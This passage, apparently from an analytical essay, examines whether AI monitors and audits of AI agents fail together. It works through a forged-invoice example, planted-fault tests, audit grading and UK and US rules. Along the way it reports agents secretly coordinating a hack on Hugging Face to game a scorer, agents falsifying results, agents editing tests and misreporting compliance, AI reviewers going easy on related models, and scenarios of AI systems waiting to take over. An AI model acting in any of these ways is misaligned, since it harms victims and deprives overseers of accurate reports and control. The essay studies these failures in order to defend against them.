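If *h* is one half, about 5,000 payments go undetected, even if the company buys forty monitors. Deliberate silence has the same effect as the shared cause in the common-shock model, but a test with planted forgeries could easily miss it. The monitors might report every planted forgery because no AI system benefits from them.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

OpenAI's July 2026 test of how well its models could hack provides some evidence on whether copies of a model act together. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent's task is to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

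*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then discovered how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700 to reporters (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The attackers obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

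How willing the agents seem to have been to attack depends on which ones you count. About 58% of the agents that used the message board took part in the attack, as did more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, only 3.5% took part, but the others can't be counted as refusals because many may never have found the board.

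ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were unintentionally impossible to break into as instructed. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and tried to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the automated scorer worked. The agents weren't seeking money or lasting power. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 21 as aiming to help other agents, though the investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest.

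The agents cooperated even though they had different software to break into and nobody had told them to work together. This weakens the argument that copies with different tasks won't act together. About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and the rest ran mostly or entirely on an unreleased research model, so the cooperation wasn't limited to copies of one model, although both models came from OpenAI.

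Their tasks were still very similar, and one trick could have helped them all. A procurement agent and an invoice monitor have more opposed jobs than two agents taking the same test. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI says it lets agents delegate work to each other in some of its training samples, and a researcher told the investigators that this kind of training could explain the behavior.

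None of the agents was assigned to catch the others, but any of them could have tried to tell a person. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and none did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no way to report. A monitor would have an instruction to report and a way to do it, so it might behave differently.

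A few agents objected. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher asking for access to data, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. One refusal among 700 agents made little difference to the attack, but a payment can be held if just one of several monitors raises an alert.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The report came out before the attack, but the attack doesn't contradict it. The events in July are good evidence that copies will sometimes cooperate on something their developer doesn't want, but weak evidence that they would cooperate to seize power or that a copy working as a monitor would join in.

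### Who noticed the attack

People and ordinary security tools noticed parts of the activity several times, as OpenAI describes in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
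| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic caused an outage and another alert, and OpenAI took the affected system offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with new restrictions in place |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face |

The June alert worked, but the people who received it let the test continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize how significant the agents' communication was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know during the attack that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

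Hugging Face had its own systems to protect, and it cut the agents off six days before OpenAI detected the activity, which supports the view that organizations with separate interests preserve some independence. But Hugging Face may also have been lucky, because many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had suddenly stopped running early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why.

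OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards and automated review that it uses in its products, so the incident didn't test AI monitors of the kind a bank might buy. OpenAI says that those safeguards and that review would have detected the attack. One of the lessons it lists is that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another".

### An investigation by a model that took part

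The most relevant evidence about monitors comes from the investigation of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The AI reviewer's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying, but said they couldn't rule it out.

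In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called the method unacceptable for any case where the models really were cooperating against people. Another asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient because it was reviewing related models or because language models tend to adopt the viewpoint of whatever they read. In Masoero's test, a reviewer from the same developer as the agent's model found more errors than an outside panel did, so such reviewers aren't always lenient.

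Agents had also falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. A company that audits an agent should therefore keep a copy of the agent's activity logs where the agent can't reach them.

Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Christiano anticipates this problem in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He says that large numbers of AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, and that people are likely to automate the work of understanding those systems too.

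### Why a takeover is harder than a fraud

A forger only has to get past the checks that happen before the money is gone. AI agents trying to take over would have to keep their money, servers and human allies until nobody could remove them, so they would also have to get past the slowest checks, such as a supplier who phones after three months and an auditor who arrives after a year.

Acting at many companies would also give more people a chance to notice. In ACFE's survey, the typical fraud discovered through a tip had lasted 12 months. If half of such frauds come to light within 12 months and the monthly chance is constant, that chance is:

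1 − 0.5^(1/12) ≈ 5.6%

If one model diverted money at 1,000 companies, people at about 56 of them would discover something in the first month. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because ACFE's figures cover only detected frauds, all committed by people.

Somebody would also have to realize that the 56 cases had one cause. Each company might treat its case as an ordinary fraud, correct a supplier record and carry on. If the companies asked the same model to investigate, it might give each a different innocent explanation.

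In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems avoid early discovery by mostly behaving themselves until they can win. He compares them to a population that waits to revolt against its government until it has a chance of succeeding. Christiano adds that if people stop every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would have served as a warning. On this view, years of clean audits would be little reassurance.

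That is possible, but it makes the argument hard to test, since a model that behaves well could be either safe or waiting. Waiting also has a drawback for the agents, because while they behave well they gain no money of their own, only the access their employers give them. An agent that then acts suddenly still faces the external controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as payment limits and human approvals. The danger depends heavily on how many of those controls companies keep, and on whether agents can change the records those controls use.

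### What would still work if every AI monitor failed

If every AI monitor stopped reporting on the same day and the manufacturer's procurement agent began diverting payments, some checks would take effect immediately, but others would take months.

| Remaining check | What it would limit | When it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits that the agent can't change | The amount lost per day | Immediately, until someone raises or overrides them |
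| Employees who approve payments from original documents | Payments that don't match the documents | Immediately, but only for as many payments as they can read |
| Reconciliation with statements directly from the bank | Payments missing from the company's books | Typically after 8 months |
| Tips from employees, customers and suppliers | Unpaid bills and other visible problems | Typically after 12 months |
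| External audit | False accounts | Typically after 18 months |

The detection times in months are ACFE's medians for fraud by people, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly anyone would catch an AI agent. A company that reconciles its accounts daily could discover a missing payment much sooner.

The limits need to cover the daily total as well as the size of each payment. With a $50,000 limit per payment and no daily cap, an agent could divert $1 million a day by making 20 payments. With a cap of $100,000 a day on payments to new accounts, the agent could take about $17 million over the 170 or so working days in eight months, or $25 million over a year. Lowering the cap to $10,000 would reduce those losses to $1.7 million and $2.5 million. The manufacturer can lower the cap in an afternoon, which limits the loss even though it can't make its suppliers complain sooner.

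At $10,000 a day from each company, the same theft at 1,000 companies would still total $1.7 billion in eight months. That would be an enormous fraud, but far from enough to overpower the world's governments.

These checks would protect the company as long as people could still act on the findings. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano warned that people might lose that ability. Once they have delegated most of their work to billions of AI systems, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the systems could stop them from reversing the change.

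In July 2026, people could still shut down a model that had caused harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of it, and cut off its own researchers' access. But that model had no customers, so no bank lost its fraud monitoring in the shutdown.

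## How to test whether checks are independent, and what the rules require

To find out how many forged invoices its own agent and monitor would both miss, the manufacturer can send forged invoices through both systems and count the ones that neither catches. It can't get this number from published experiments, because none of them used its models, instructions or invoices.

### Listing what the checks share

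The test starts with a list of every check between the procurement agent and a payment. Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit procedure also starts with a list. They record the tools, credentials and memory of the agent and of any agent that audits it, along with the systems each can act on. They then compare this list with the company's login and password systems, because doing so may reveal forgotten accounts.

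For each check, the company also records where its data comes from and its model lineage, meaning the base model, version and vendor components behind it. The manufacturer's list might look like this:

| Check | Model | Source of its data |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent's own review | Developer X, version 4 | Supplier emails, through a document reader |
| Invoice monitor | Developer X, version 4 | The same document reader |
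| Bank-details rule | None | A supplier file that the agent can edit |
| Bank's fraud score | The bank's own statistical model | The bank's payment records |

The agent and the invoice monitor share a model and a document reader, so the company should test that pair first. If a vendor won't disclose which model its monitor uses, it's safest to assume the monitor uses the same model as the agent.

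The list has to describe what is running now, which may differ from what the vendor sold. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Taiko Toeda's account of a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. A buyer who recorded only the package's name and version would have thought the rules were working.

### Five hundred forged invoices

Suppose the manufacturer's internal auditors plant 500 forged invoices among several thousand genuine ones. They hide the list of forgeries from everyone who runs the agent or the monitor, and they set the payment system to hold any planted invoice that gets through. The agent and the monitor each review all 500. Each misses 50, including 27 that both miss.

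If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss a tenth of the agent's 50, or 5. Chance would usually put the number between 1 and 9, so 27 is far too many to be luck. The earlier formula for the miss correlation gives:

ρ = (27/500 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.49

The monitor stops 23 of the 50 forgeries that the agent would have paid. A company that assumed independence would have expected it to stop 45.

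The estimate is rough because it depends on a few dozen misses. A standard 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.36 to 0.62, so the monitor might stop anywhere from 34% to 58% of the forgeries the agent misses. Planting 2,000 invoices instead of 500 would halve that interval's width. If each system missed only 1% of forgeries, 500 invoices would be far too few, since the auditors would have about five misses from each system to compare.

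The auditors should then read the 27 invoices. Suppose 18 of them have the new bank details on the second page, and the document reader passes on only the first. Once the company fixes the reader, both systems catch those 18, which removes two thirds of the joint misses without changing either model. Each system still misses 32 invoices, including 9 that both miss, so the correlation falls to 0.23 and the monitor stops 23 of the agent's 32 misses.

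When the cause is less obvious than that, a high correlation doesn't prove that the shared model caused it, because some forgeries may just be harder to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Suppose 400 of the planted forgeries are crude and 100 are skillful, and each system misses 1% of the crude ones and 46% of the skillful ones. Each then misses 50 in total. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both will miss about 21 of the same forgeries. The auditors can separate the two explanations by running a monitor from another developer on the same 500 invoices. If it is about as accurate as the current one and also misses about 27 of the agent's 50, changing developers won't help much.

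Adding a third checker helps distinguish a shared cause from differences in difficulty, but 500 invoices may not be enough. On the earlier figures, three checkers would all miss about 23 invoices if there is a shared cause and about 16 if difficulty varies, which is too close to tell apart reliably. With nine checkers, the predictions are 23 and 5.

The auditors also need to count false alarms on the genuine invoices. Certisyn, the verification company whose survey had the truncated pages, ran 2,940 evaluations of its own tool and reported no false flags on 60 fault-free controls. That is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags 5% of good records would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 60. At that rate, the manufacturer's staff would have to clear 50 false alarms for every 1,000 genuine invoices.

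### How planted faults differ from real ones

The auditors can plant only the kinds of fraud they have thought of, while a real forger can try something new, watch which invoices the company pays and send more like them. Planted invoices may also look artificial, for example because no earlier emails relate to them, and a model might treat an obvious test differently from its normal work.

Past cases make better material, but they leave out whatever the company never caught. If the auditors copy only the frauds that the monitor detected last year, the monitor will do well on the test. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, based on an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organization SaferAI. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, the tests can end up with the same consistent blind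 spots as the agents. The manufacturer could reduce this problem in its fraud test by including frauds that suppliers, banks or outside investigators discovered.

The share of fraud that both systems miss also depends on the mix of fraud types. In the example with crude and skillful forgeries, a fifth are skillful and about 4% of all forgeries get past both systems. If half of the forgeries that criminals send are skillful, about 11% would get past both. The auditors should therefore report the results for each type of fraud separately, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, and combine them only if they have some idea how common each type is.

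### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies to the versions the auditors tested. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis looks at how AI developers monitor their own coding agents, where a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live. According to Help Net Security, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behavior until somebody updates them.

Suppose the manufacturer's vendors update both the agent and the monitor, and each system now misses 40 of the 500 forgeries instead of 50. Each vendor could advertise an improvement, but if both systems now miss the same 35 invoices, the correlation between their misses has risen to 0.86, and 35 forgeries get past both systems, up from 27.

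The company should repeat the test whenever a model, a prompt or the document reader changes, which is another reason to require vendors to announce updates. Each time, it should reuse some of the old forgeries to compare results, and add new ones in case either vendor has tuned its product to the old set.

### Grading who controls the audit, its technology and its evidence

A planted-fault test covers only the checks that took part and can't show whether someone rewrote the records afterwards. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading method covers more. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales and take the lowest as its overall grade.

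| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
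| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate source of data | Records from secure hardware that proves which code produced them |

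They use the lowest grade because an attacker needs only one weakness. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. When a vendor won't disclose a system's lineage, the technology grade can't be higher than 1. That cap could affect many buyers, since few UK financial firms claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy.

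Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scale to a procurement agent much like the manufacturer's. If the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions, the audit gets 0 for control, technology and evidence. They also grade the internal audit whose catch rate they calculated, which uses a second agent from the same model family. It gets 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is still 0.

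In the best of the three arrangements, an outside firm repeats the invoice matching with another vendor's model and a fixed rule engine. The agent runs on secure hardware and signs each record, and an outside witness keeps a copy of the log's digital fingerprint so that nobody can rewrite an entry unnoticed. This arrangement scores 2 for control and 3 for everything else, for an overall grade of 2. The overall grade would rise to 3 if someone other than the company appointed and paid the auditor, even without better technology.

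The overall grade is an imperfect guide to how well an audit detects faults. The internal team with another developer's model and tamper-evident records did well in Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations but has a grade of only 1. Its lowest detection rate for any kind of fault was 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit with 2 on every scale, although the order reverses under their less generous assumption. A regulator-appointed auditor with different technology but ordinary provider logs also has a grade of 1, and it detects none of the log tampering.

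These percentages come from assumed inputs, so they can't show which arrangement is better. But they do show that a grade of 2 for control may not be worth the same as a grade of 2 for technology, though the lowest-grade rule treats them as equal. Averaging the three grades would be worse. Across all 64 combinations, the average gives an audit too much credit 92% of the time, by their measure, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

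Another weakness of the technology scale is that it gives credit for changing vendors, although the one experiment that separated a change of vendor from a change of model found no detectable benefit from changing vendors. The manufacturer could move from grade 1 to grade 2 without catching any more fraud. The scale also leaves out the auditor's skill. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". A company would do better to publish all three grades alongside its planted-fault results than the lowest grade alone.

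### What each remedy costs

At the rates in the planted-fault test, 540 of every 10,000 forged invoices would get past both the agent and the monitor. The table compares ways to reduce that number, assuming that an employee takes ten minutes to repeat a check by hand and misses 10% of forgeries, independently of the two systems.

| Remedy | Main cost | Forged invoices that still get through |
|---|---|---|
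| A rule that compares bank details with a file the agent can't edit | Setup, and a phone call whenever a supplier's details change | None, if every forgery changes the details |
| Replacing the monitor with an equally accurate one from another developer | A new contract and security review | 320 to 450 |
| An employee repeats the check on a random 5% of invoices | About 830 hours per 100,000 invoices | About 516 |
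| An employee repeats the check on every invoice | About 16,700 hours per 100,000 invoices | 54 |
| Records that the agent can't change | Secure storage and setup | 540, though later reviewers have a better chance of finding them |

The range for the new monitor comes from the correlations of 0.24 to 0.39 in the earlier experiments. The rule looks best because changed bank details are what it tests for. It would not catch an inflated price or an invoice for goods that never arrived.

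Repeating every check by hand would take about ten full-time employees per 100,000 invoices, and few companies would pay for that after buying an agent to do the work. The random sample stops only about 24 of the 540 forgeries, but it lets the company estimate how many its automated checks miss. Manual checking is more efficient when a rule selects the invoices. If 2% of invoices have new bank details, phoning each of those suppliers for ten minutes takes about 330 hours per 100,000 invoices and covers every forgery of this type.

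The employee has to work from the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier file. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers of an agent's code tend to accept the explanation that comes with it, and the explanation may be wrong. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents broke their instructions to pass programming tests, for example by editing the test file. Only 30% of their reports explained the conflict clearly, and 22% described rule-breaking code as compliant. When the instructions included one more sentence stating the rule, every model stopped cheating, so clear instructions are an easy remedy to try. But those agents were writing code, and a reviewer still can't tell an honest report from a false one by reading only the report.

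### Random audits and evidence that survives

Records that an agent can't change don't stop a payment, but they may deter an agent that would otherwise expect to hide the payment. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this in a working paper from October 2026. According to Market Business News, a provider in the model sets an agent's objective and chooses when to inspect its work. The agent can then follow the rules or break them, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort hiding what it did.

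More frequent inspection deters some violations but gives the remaining violators more reason to hide. Suppose agents at a company make 100 improper payments a year and auditors find 60 of them. After the company doubles its audits, the agents make 70 improper payments but hide them better, and the auditors find 28. The number of detected payments has fallen by more than half, but the number of undetected ones has risen from 40 to 42.

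In Gans and Holden's model, even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent, on three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know in advance which actions the auditors will check, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty. A simplified version shows why surviving evidence matters so much. If auditors check a fraction *a* of payments, the evidence survives with probability *s*, and the penalty is *F*, an improper payment that is worth *g* to the agent isn't worth making when:

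a × s × F > g

If 2% of payments are audited and the evidence always survives, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain to deter fraud. If the evidence survives half the time, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. If the agent can always erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

Gans and Holden did not test this theoretical result on working agents. The result also assumes that whoever runs the audits can set the agent's penalties. The manufacturer rents its agent's model and can't retrain it, so it has little control over *F*, but it controls where it keeps the logs and how it picks the payments to audit.

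Gans and Holden also consider a task the agent can't complete properly. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, and the worst penalty for cheating is losing that credit, cheating may look better than stopping. They suggest giving credit for recognizing that the task can't be done safely. This may be a practical concern, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. A procurement agent that gets credit for every invoice it clears has a similar reason not to report one it can't match.

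Secure logs are less useful if nobody can follow them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents share a job, the reasoning behind a decision may be scattered across their separate logs. The manufacturer could give each invoice one reference number and require every agent to record it, so that an auditor can put the steps together.

### What audit rules mean by independence

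None of this testing is routine in audits. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, reviewed the six largest audit firms in 2025. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the FRC found that none formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. Firms that don't monitor this are unlikely to know which faults two tools both miss.

The FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes a framework for deciding how much confidence to place in a tool's output. The examples include summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts to test a company's revenue. The announcement doesn't mention models shared with the client, but the auditor judges how much checking the output needs and could decide that a shared model calls for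 extra checks.

Further guidance in November dealt with independence directly, though mainly as a commercial matter. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the FRC thinks sharing these insights with audited companies may threaten auditors' independence, but that it doesn't ban the use of AI. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reports that the FRC also warned firms not to exaggerate their technology to sell clients more services. But an auditor who sells a client no extra services can still use a model with the same blind spots as the client's.

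The FRC's Ethical Standard might be broad enough to cover shared models. The FRC's *Audit and Ethical Guidance* explains that auditors have to consider threats to independence as an objective, reasonable and informed third party would see them. Someone who knew that an audit tool missed 27 of the 50 forgeries that the client's agent had missed might reasonably object. But covering shared models would extend independence well beyond the interests, relationships and past work on IESBA's list of threats.

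Ghanem and Al-Bander find the same gap in several other rules. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organizations that certify how companies manage AI, requires certifiers to be impartial but doesn't address the technology they share with the companies they certify. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its definition of an independent auditor concerns only who the auditor is. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of public companies, emphasizes human supervision of generative AI.

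The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require protection against tampering. The UK government's September 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI recommends testing by people outside the project team. A department could follow that advice and lower its own risk score even if the outside testers used the same model family as the system they tested.

### What financial regulators ask of banks

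Rules on model risk, the risk of losses from a wrong or misused model, address the problem more directly. US bank regulators' 2011 guidance told banks to consider whether several models relied on common assumptions, data or methods, since one fault could then affect all of them. US guidance from April 2026 reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank can't assume that advice covers its AI agents. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 asks banks for independent validation of their models, which again means independence from the models' developers.

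In its October 2026 guidance, the Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms should also stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and report significant AI failures and near-misses.

These expectations are part of operational resilience, which is mostly about keeping services running. A bank could list its suppliers and arrange a replacement model without finding out whether its payment agent and its fraud monitor miss the same forged invoices. It could check for this by including a planted-fault test in the stress test and treating any forgery that gets past both systems as a near-miss.
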